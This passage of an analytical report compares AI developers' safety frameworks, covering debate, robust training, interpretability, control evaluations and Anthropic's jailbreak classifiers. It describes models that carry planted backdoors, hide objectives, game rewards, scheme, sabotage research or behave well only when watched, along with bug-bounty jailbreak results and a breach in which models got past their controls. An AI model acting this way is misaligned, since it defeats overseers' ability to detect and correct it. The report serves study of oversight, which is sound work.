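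The gain is statistically significant, but the judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. A training signal this noisy would often reward the wrong debater. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

AI judges may matter more in practice, because human oversight is too expensive for most of training. Their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

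*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. In its version of debate, one model answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

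In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique also did about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals, which fits poorly with a theory that relies on long arguments for its power. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters, and rebuttals might matter more in training.

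No developer could responsibly make debate a required safeguard on this evidence. Elasky and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check, but oversight is most needed where no such check exists. They also propose testing before deployment whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. They call their finding a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. If the finding holds up, a framework could include a condition like this without guaranteeing that debate works everywhere.

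### Guiding behaviour and robust training

A developer with a good oversight signal still has to train the model with it, a step Shah and colleagues call guiding model behaviour. Careful judgments are expensive, so the aim is to get as much information as possible from each one. When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice carries at most about one bit of information, however long the rater thought about it. Written criticism, or feedback on each step of a task, carries more. If this research succeeded, a developer could train a model to follow a detailed policy using a limited number of expert judgments. Training a model well on so little feedback, and getting the lessons to carry over to new cases, remain research problems.

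A 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which Shah and colleagues describe, is an example of progress. A model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to write easy tests if training rewards it for passing them. Farquhar and colleagues limited how many steps ahead the model was trained to optimize for, so that success in the programming step did not reward the earlier choice of tests. An overseer instead rewarded tests that looked useful in their own right. This prevented multi-step reward hacking without requiring the overseer to detect it.

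Training a model with this method may make it worse at long-term planning. It is also hard to prove that the method works in a particular case. Shah and colleagues point out that it helps most when an overseer would have missed the problem, which is when there is little evidence to put in a safety case. By contrast, a red team that fails to break a misuse classifier still leaves a record of what it tried, which can be used as evidence.

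Other researchers are now training models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

A model may behave well in every case its developers thought of but badly in a rare one they missed. In robust training, developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on those too. If this worked fully, the model would also behave well in situations that nobody had anticipated.

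Shah and colleagues are unsure whether the search produces a robust model or only removes the failures that are easiest to find. In their most extreme example, a model misbehaves only when shown the prime factors of a very large number. The model can easily check the factors, but testers may have no practical way to find them, and so never create the input that triggers the failure. Testers could instead adjust the model's internal activity to mimic seeing the factors, but this could create unrealistic cases, including ones where the model treats the bad action as what its developer wants.

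When a mitigation appears to work, the model may only have learned to hide the bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some tools out of training so they remain useful as tests.

Researchers are still working out which data teaches which behaviour, so a rule that specified the right training set would be mostly guesswork. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this planted behaviour, though the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by itself. In 2025, Hu and colleagues found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack rewards.

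### Interpretability and uncertainty estimation

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Its main appeal is that good enough tools could detect deception even in a model that passes every behavioural test, because the computations behind deceptive and honest answers should differ. Such tools could also show whether a model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. They might eventually support a safety case that does not depend on testing every possible input.

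Shah and colleagues say the field is nowhere near this. They compare seven kinds of interpretability technique by how much confidence each gives in its conclusions, and rate five as low, two as medium and none as high. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. It takes little compute and is often useful, but it doesn't normally show that the model uses the concept. Tracing an algorithm through the model's weights could give more confidence, but so far it has worked mostly on small or toy models.

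In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditing methods by giving a model a hidden objective and training it not to reveal it. Teams that did not know the objective then examined the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. According to Shah and colleagues, several teams found the objective, but their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. This is encouraging for developers, which have their own training data. But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas a real audit would also have to establish when it was safe to stop looking.

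Uncertainty estimation could help a developer decide which cases need thorough review. Developers can't thoroughly review everything their models do, so they need a lightweight monitor to pass on the doubtful cases, which would be easier if the monitor's stated confidence were reliable. Shah and colleagues call language models "spotty" at reporting their own uncertainty, and the standard statistical methods are often difficult to apply to models this large. Many methods also assume that the system being judged won't change its behaviour in response, but a misaligned model might.

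In debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. But when similar judges discussed a question as a group, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, even when the correct minority had been more confident at the start. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. A monitoring system in which several copies of the same model discuss each case could therefore lose a correct warning that one copy had raised.

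These five lines support the first half of the reply, because none gives developers a method they could require today with a clear standard for success. Whether that justifies treating misuse differently depends on why work on misuse got ahead, and by how much.

### Why misuse had a head start

Work on misuse could borrow from fields that have dealt with hostile people for decades. Banks check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. In the United States, banks must report transactions above $10,000, and after some customers split large payments to avoid this, doing so became a crime. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen requests against lists of dangerous pathogens. Shah and colleagues use these examples to explain how an AI developer could vet users and monitor what they do. Computer security also provides threat models and ways to protect model weights.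 Some of this applies to misalignment, mainly to controlling what a model can access, but it helps less with giving a model the right goals.

Testers can also imitate people who misuse models, since someone paid to jailbreak a model does much the same thing as someone who wants to misuse it. They can imitate a misaligned model too, by prompting or training a copy to cause harm, and then check whether the safeguards stop it. Shah and colleagues call this a control evaluation. It tests the safeguards but doesn't reveal whether the original model would try to cause harm, and a model that intended to might behave well because it recognised the test.

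The third reason is what Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They think developers of most technologies should make most of their safety progress by releasing products in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. But developers can't wait for the first incident when the harm could be severe enough to significantly damage humanity. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they couldn't risk testing it. However, early precautions rest on limited evidence and may turn out to be unworkable, excessive or unnecessary.

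They compromise by working now on risks from capabilities they can foresee and leaving more speculative ones until later. This relies on AI progress being roughly continuous, without a sudden jump to a dangerous capability that nobody had prepared for. They acknowledge that progress could still become very fast in calendar time, and hope that AI will speed up safety research as well.

The evidence dilemma is a good reason to expect mistakes, but a weak explanation for treating the two risks differently. Shah and colleagues apply it to severe harms in general, and a developer that wants to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack can't wait for one to happen either. The dilemma is worse for misalignment because researchers often have to create an artificial example of a misaligned model before they can study it, whereas malicious people already exist. That difference has narrowed since the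 agenda came out in April 2025, because the Hugging Face breach was a real case of models getting past their controls.

### Anthropic's case against detailed advance rules

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it gave its account of why detailed rules are hard to write. In 2023 it had defined its second and third AI Safety Levels in considerable detail, but it left the higher levels largely undefined because the models they would apply to were still several generations away. It hoped to define those levels more fully once it knew more.

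The thresholds turned out to be more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. However, it found that it couldn't make a good argument for action by governments and other developers when it wasn't sure its own models had crossed the threshold.

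This does show that writing rules in advance is hard, but Anthropic's examples concern misuse and theft. Its main example of an immature science of evaluation is biology, where threat models and experts were supposedly available. Another of its examples is a level of weight security that RAND considers currently impossible and likely to require help from the national security community. If uncertainty in these areas did not stop Anthropic from writing rules in 2023, uncertainty about misalignment can't be the whole reason for having fewer rules for it.

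Immature science is only one of the reasons Anthropic gives. The others are that the political climate is hostile to regulation and that a single company might be unable to put the higher-level safeguards in place. Anthropic thought that defining those levels to be easy to meet would defeat their purpose, so it chose the goals in its roadmap instead, which it says should be ambitious but achievable.

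GovAI notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, explained the reasoning at greater length in a blog post. Another justification for the change, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The people deciding whether a model was dangerous would then have a reason to conclude that it wasn't, and the public might get a misleading picture of the risk.

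This is a serious objection to strict rules, although it applies equally to misuse. A developer could also respond to it without dropping the consequence, for example by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports under certain conditions, but Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet meet them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes Karnofsky as believing that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals are better. He notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. He also objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Such a commitment can't become obsolete in the way a promise to use a particular technique can, because it doesn't specify how to make a model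 safe. It does require someone to decide what counts as dangerous, which Anthropic had trouble doing.

Anthropic's account also contains evidence for setting rules early. The company says its policy succeeded in pushing it to develop stronger safeguards. To meet the third safety level, it had to build increasingly accurate classifiers for dangerous questions and answers. The demanding requirement came before the method and helped to produce it, which undercuts the claim that developers have to wait for a method before they can require a result. A rule about alignment might not have the same effect, since classifiers were an achievable engineering target and nobody knows how far away a reliable test of a model's goals is.

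### A missing method and a missing stopping rule

Misuse thresholds are less scientific than the contrast with misalignment suggests. Shah and colleagues take the example of a model that can "meaningfully" help an amateur with a biological weapon, and note that someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Testers can't ethically find out whether an amateur could really build such a weapon, so they have to use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on how to make a pathogen. Researchers also haven't settled how hard to try to elicit a skill from a model before concluding that the model lacks it.

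The methods for checking safeguards were immature too, yet developers still wrote misuse thresholds with consequences attached. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring for misuse as a nascent field and say that red teamers often disagree about the goals of red teaming, who should be on the team and how serious a finding has to be. Removing a dangerous capability from a trained model has remained elusive. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers resist deliberate attacks without solving that problem, which is related to the problem of language model jailbreaks.

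Someone who holds the immaturity view could answer that a rough test is better than none. A multiple-choice biology exam measures something relevant to weapons, while good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence about a model that might be hiding its intentions. This is a fair reason not to set a propensity threshold yet, but a stopping rule doesn't need one because it can start from a model's capabilities.

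Such a rule could require the developer to test whether the model can cause severe harm if it tries, including whether it can hide what it is doing. As long as it can't, an inability argument is enough and work continues. Once it can, the developer needs a different safety argument, which someone must approve before the model goes into use. Without an adequate argument, the developer doesn't use the model.

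Shah and colleagues think inability arguments may soon stop working, and they describe three arguments that could replace them. A developer might show that it would notice harmful actions in time to stop them. It might argue that training rewarded the right goals, if it can also show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. Or it might understand the model's internals well enough to certify it, which they say is currently far off. If all of these arguments fail, the state of the science explains why the developer has to stop, but it doesn't justify leaving stopping out of the framework.

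Some rules already work this way, including Google DeepMind's requirement of a safety case at its Critical levels for AI research and OpenAI's halt at Critical capability. Developers may not follow these rules under pressure, but they wrote them without first solving alignment.

The best argument against extending such rules is that a stopping rule could become a ban of unknown length if nobody knows how to satisfy its condition. Part of Anthropic's case against pausing alone is that it would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research. This may be a good reason not to stop alone, but it is an argument about competition, and it would apply just as well to a proven safeguard that was slow or expensive to install. A developer that relies on this argument should admit that it might continue despite the risk, which is different from saying that the research is young.

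### How older industries treat unproven methods

Aviation and nuclear power also have hazards that engineers can't remove or measure perfectly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases in industries like these with those AI researchers have proposed. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice.

On one point, they agree with people who distrust premature rules. They criticise a proposal to turn arguments from AI safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change as engineers learn more. Safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue how it has met them. A framework in this style would require the developer to show that it had dealt with the risk, by whatever means it could defend. The framework would not have to name debate or any other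 alignment technique.

Developers have to make that argument even while the methods are immature. A safety case begins when development begins and continues until the system goes out of service. The developer identifies the hazards and first tries to eliminate them. Where it can't, it makes the harm less likely or less severe. It then records the remaining risk, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. If a safeguard is doubtful, the safety case must still include the hazard, and the risk owner has more risk to account for.

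Feakins and colleagues particularly criticize arguments that rest on tests shortly before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed a flight test. For an AI developer, this would mean considering misalignment before training starts. If a new design was expected to improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder to read, the developer would have to weigh that before building it. Most of the rules in the current frameworks take effect only after a test has found a dangerous capability.

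They apply the same approach to a misuse risk and a misalignment risk. Their example safety case covers both help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals. The evidence for each risk is different, but for both the developer must describe what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence on deceptive alignment would be weaker, and a reader could see that. Using one approach for both risks is hard to reconcile with the idea that a young science calls for a different kind of document.

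One of their examples also shows how a developer could use an imperfect method. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a form of training reduced scheming in their tests from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit argument for risk reduction, and treat the remaining risk as something the developer may choose to accept. The developer would still need to explain why under 1% was low enough and whether behaviour in tests reliably predicted behaviour elsewhere.

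Safety rules in older industries don't necessarily require the automatic stop that some critics want. British safety regulation relies on reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may go ahead despite some remaining risk if reducing it further would take effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for AI because the usual calculation, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, breaks down when the harm could be the end of humanity. But the principle doesn't settle the dispute, because a developer could claim that waiting years for better alignment research was disproportionate, and a critic could reply that almost no delay is disproportionate when the possible harm is that large.

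In most safety-critical industries, companies don't settle such questions entirely by themselves. Carmakers, for example, can follow an international standard, ISO 26262, that sets safety levels for different components. Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI does not yet have equivalent standards, and they consider setting its safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. Their own example is only illustrative, and no developer has put it into practice. Without outside standards, a developer using their approach would still decide for itself which risks were reasonable to accept, but it would have to record the decision and its reasons.

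## The view that the contrast is overdrawn

People who think the contrast is overdrawn agree that developers make both firm and vague promises, but they dispute that the firm ones are mainly about misuse and the vague ones mainly about misalignment. Some defences work against both risks, developers' plans for misalignment have become more specific since 2025, and several promises about misuse have exceptions.

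### Defences that work against both risks

A developer can limit what a model can do without knowing its goals. A bank requires a second signature on large transfers without knowing whether any particular clerk is dishonest. Google DeepMind's plan to treat the model as an untrusted insider rests on the same reasoning, so it doesn't require a solution to alignment.

This also suits the timeline of Shah and colleagues, who find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. They therefore favour measures that a company can quickly add to its existing development process over approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They particularly value monitoring because it should improve as AI does.

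Misuse safeguards and misalignment mitigations overlap most in monitoring. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a pathogen can work whether a person or another AI system asked for them. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that refusals and usage monitoring also limit a misaligned model's use of its own or another model's capabilities.

The access controls used against misuse and misalignment overlap less than their shared name suggests. Developers guard against misuse by restricting which people can use a model, and against misalignment by restricting which files, passwords and tools the model can use.

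Protecting a model's weights helps if the model tries to copy them out of the company, but a model can sabotage research without any theft. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025. It explained that the dangers at its threshold for automated AI research generally came from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company and did not depend on theft. A high security level at such a threshold is therefore weaker evidence of preparation for misalignment than it looks.

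Developers have started to plan for misuse and misalignment together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and protects against both risks after public release.

All these defences are limited because they contain the harm without removing the unwanted goal. A model that behaves well because it is monitored may behave differently when a monitor fails or when the company gives it more access. Misuse safeguards have a similar limit, since a classifier does not change a terrorist's intentions. But a developer can ban a malicious user permanently, whereas it usually wants to give a capable model more work.

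### What Anthropic plans for automated research

The most specific recent plans are in the part of Anthropic's policy that deals with AI systems automating research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold for such automation met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches, or Anthropic expects it to reach, double the rate it would have had without much help from AI. In this second case, it must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

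Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which multiply to a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so one year at double the rate would bring about the same.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. It acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define in practice, but by the November filing that Zinner quotes, it considered the threshold met.

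For this threshold, Anthropic says it will keep central logs of all critical AI development work. It will use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from Claude's Constitution, and worrying behaviour by insiders, both staff and AI systems. It will also systematically assess its models' alignment, using interpretability, and test its auditing methods by trying to defeat them. It will report the results publicly, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

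This is much more than a list of research problems, and the rules for outside review are especially detailed. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and together they see the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims. A full review is mandatory when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic now considers the threshold met, its next heavily redacted report should need one. However, the policy lets Anthropic go ahead even if the reviewers disagree.

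### The roadmap and its grades

Most of these plans also appear as goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic hopes that publishing goals will push its departments to cooperate on them, and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) lists five goals with target dates:

- a policy proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, by 15 December 2026
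- AI systems that investigate attacks by users with little or no human involvement, by 1 January 2027
- progress towards "eyes on everything", Anthropic's name for the central logs and the AI that searches them, by 1 January 2027
- a policy framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027
- a broad strengthening of security, by 1 July 2027

The "eyes on everything" goal concerns misalignment as well as theft and human sabotage, but no dated goal has been about alignment alone since Anthropic retired the one on Claude's Constitution. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old goals and their outcomes, gives the Constitution goal a target date of 1 October but does not mark it as completed or missed.

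Part of that goal was to check a representative sample of training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution. Anthropic did this, found nothing that its existing reviews were missing, and stopped doing it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is reasonable, but this one covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about problems that Claude would miss or had reason to hide.

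Another part of the goal, since removed from the roadmap, was to run an alignment audit before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report. Some internal models could go into use before their audit was finished. The audit was the closest thing in the roadmap to a checkpoint for misalignment. The policy still promises systematic alignment assessments, but according to a footnote, its list of company plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Without the goal, the main basis for the promise is a rule that Risk Reports must include alignment evaluations. Anthropic can't quietly abandon the assessments, but it has more freedom over how and when to do them.

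The one specific commitment that remains is to update the public constitution within 90 days. The 90 days originally began when Anthropic updated the constitution internally. In July, Anthropic changed this so that they begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version.

Anthropic has graded its security goals more definitely, though somewhat generously. One goal was a project to explore how it would work under extreme security, including isolated networks and physical protections. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not concentrated on the physical protections. In a related project, it built a working prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, which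 would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly changed a model.

Anthropic also finished an internal report on customer data retention three days early. It then decided not to set the follow-up goal it had considered, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Anthropic is unusually open in these records about changes and omissions, which lets outsiders see that the alignment goal disappeared. But it grades its own work, and GovAI notes that the roadmap and Risk Reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

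### Exceptions in the promises about misuse

Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It put its more demanding security standard among the recommendations, which it doesn't promise to meet alone. For models that could help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it recommends roughly Security Level 4, the second highest of RAND's five levels.

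Anthropic unilaterally promises protection for such models that is at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses, along with policy recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat. This is a poor match for the danger, because Anthropic describes the ASL-3 deployment standard as mainly a defence against people with fairly modest resources and expertise. The threshold for new weapons involves a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

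In version 3.0, Anthropic also says it expects to meet its own industry recommendation for existing types of weapon and for misaligned systems, but it does not say this for new types of weapon. thezvi noticed this difference, and version 3.4 keeps it. On this point, Anthropic's statement about misalignment is stronger than its statement about the more severe form of misuse.

As thezvi also points out, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons and has no threshold for cyberattacks, which are central to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Version 3.4 added neither the weapons nor a cyberattack threshold. Anthropic's policy therefore contains more about misaligned AI than about AI-assisted hacking.

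Anthropic also loosened its rules before the 2026 rewrite. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that catastrophic weapons misuse would require many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but the episode shows that a company can change even a detailed misuse standard shortly before it has to meet it.

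OpenAI's exception applies if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements for that capability, but it must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

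Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower and allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards only under those conditions. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not limit this to the same conditions. OpenAI may change the clause in the revision it announced in August 2026.

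There is a good reason for competition to affect promises about misuse more than promises about misalignment. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, one developer's refusal prevents less harm. A developer's own misaligned model is an additional danger whatever its rivals have released. Google DeepMind's rules on rivals' models reflect this difference, but OpenAI's clause does not, because it applies to a whole area of capability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could therefore reduce safeguards against misalignment too.

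Anthropic's policy also covers the opposite case. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, one Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

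### Activities and pass marks

Critics can accept all of this and still answer that a company can keep thorough logs and publish thorough reports without making anyone safe. A safeguard requirement needs a pass mark, a result that the safeguard must achieve before the company may go ahead.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for every safeguard it selects against misuse or misalignment, the company is supposed to identify a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it should reach. The framework doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

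The table applies the critics' test to the main goals that Anthropic has set in its roadmap since February 2026.

| Goal | Target date | What counts as success | Is there a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finding jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants | Yes, for the search method, but not for the classifiers |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | "Effective" investigations with little or no human involvement | No, unless Anthropic defines "effective" |
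| Broad strengthening of security | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Partly; it counts improvements made, not attacks stopped |
| Exploratory security projects | 30 September 2026 | An inventory with costs, and a prototype | No, these are pieces of work to deliver |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Complete central records, analysed by AI | For the records, but not for what the analysis must catch |
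| Constitution: public text | 1 October 2026 | Updates within 90 days | Yes, but for a document |
| Constitution: training data and alignment assessments | 1 October 2026 | Regular checks with published findings | No result would hold back a model |
| Data retention | 1 April 2026 | An internal report | No, this is a piece of work to deliver |
| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | Publication | No, this is a piece of work to deliver |
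| Policy on independent evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Publication | No, this is a piece of work to deliver |
| Policy on the pace of development | 15 January 2027 | A proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one | No, this is a piece of work to deliver |

The critics are right about the alignment goals. Anthropic could have completed every assessment it planned, found something alarming and still met the goal. "Eyes on everything" is more promising, because an auditor could compare the logs with the work that took place. But to count as a safeguard against misalignment, it would also need a minimum standard for detection, such as the share of staged sabotage attempts the system must catch.

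The misuse goals do only slightly better. Anthropic passed the one demanding test it had set, for finding jailbreaks, but it made the comparison on biological weapons classifiers, and the goal also covered chemical weapons. A better search method also doesn't determine how many jailbreaks are too many. The policy doesn't set a limit either because, as thezvi objects, version 3.0 has no checkpoint that a model must pass before release.

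The clearest minimum standard in Anthropic's current plans is outside the roadmap. For existing types of weapon, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This sets a minimum, however well those classifiers work, and Anthropic has set nothing like it for monitoring misaligned models. But the promise covers a safeguard that Anthropic had already built and could afford without help from other companies. New types of weapon are also a misuse risk, but adequate protection against them would be harder and more expensive, and Anthropic offers no minimum standard that matches the danger.

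## How well the misuse safeguards hold up

Critics who see a serious gap treat misuse safeguards as the standard that work on misalignment should meet. People who attribute the gap to misalignment being a younger science assume that developers already know how to build and test misuse safeguards. If these safeguards broke easily, both arguments would be weaker, and the view that the contrast is exaggerated would be stronger. Anyone with an ordinary account can test a model's refusals and classifiers by attacking them, but outsiders learn very little about access controls or the security of model weights.

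### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented case of a developer moving from a capability threshold to a working safeguard. The threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to have the protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. It wanted them working before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice running them.

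Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had seen. These results didn't establish that it had crossed the threshold, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, so it switched the protections on and kept studying the model, reserving the right to switch them off. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved less and did not need them.

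A rule that required stronger protections only after a model was proven dangerous would have let Anthropic release Opus 4 with weaker ones while testing continued. Anthropic notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold, so such a rule would have delayed stronger protections longest for the models most likely to need them.

Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time, requires a lot of knowledge and often fails, so an amateur would need reliable help with many questions. Anthropic therefore focused the safeguards on universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. It did not try to stop the model from ever stating one widely available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold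 also covered three other kinds.

Anthropic supports the classifiers with several slower safeguards. It reviews conversations afterwards, pays people who report jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When it learns of one, it can have a model write many similar attacks and then train a classifier to block them. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

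The policy required Anthropic to test these defences by red teaming. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or a pass mark, because the right mark would depend on how well the company monitors for jailbreaks and how fast it responds. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic concluded that it was, but disclosed that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and said it had identified fixes for them.

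### What the classifiers stop

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind these classifiers. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers translate and rephrase these, add known styles of jailbreak, and train two classifiers on the result. One checks what the user types. The other estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) of the model's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer is cut off. To cover a new danger, researchers can revise the list and generate new examples.

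Anthropic first had people try to jailbreak a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got fully comparable detail on more than six. One apparent success came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

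Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The new classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusal training alone had therefore stopped about one in seven attempts, in a collection that included many of the most effective known attacks. With the classifiers, refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

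In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak the system for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attempts for five days. By the end of the seventh, four people had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions, and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into the prototype's clean record, which rested on a similar amount of effort.

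*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixes a weakness in the original design, which judged questions and answers separately. It replaces the two classifiers with one that evaluates the answer in the context of the question. This classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so a less compute-intensive first stage screens all traffic and sends it only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

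The table compares the four systems tested. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

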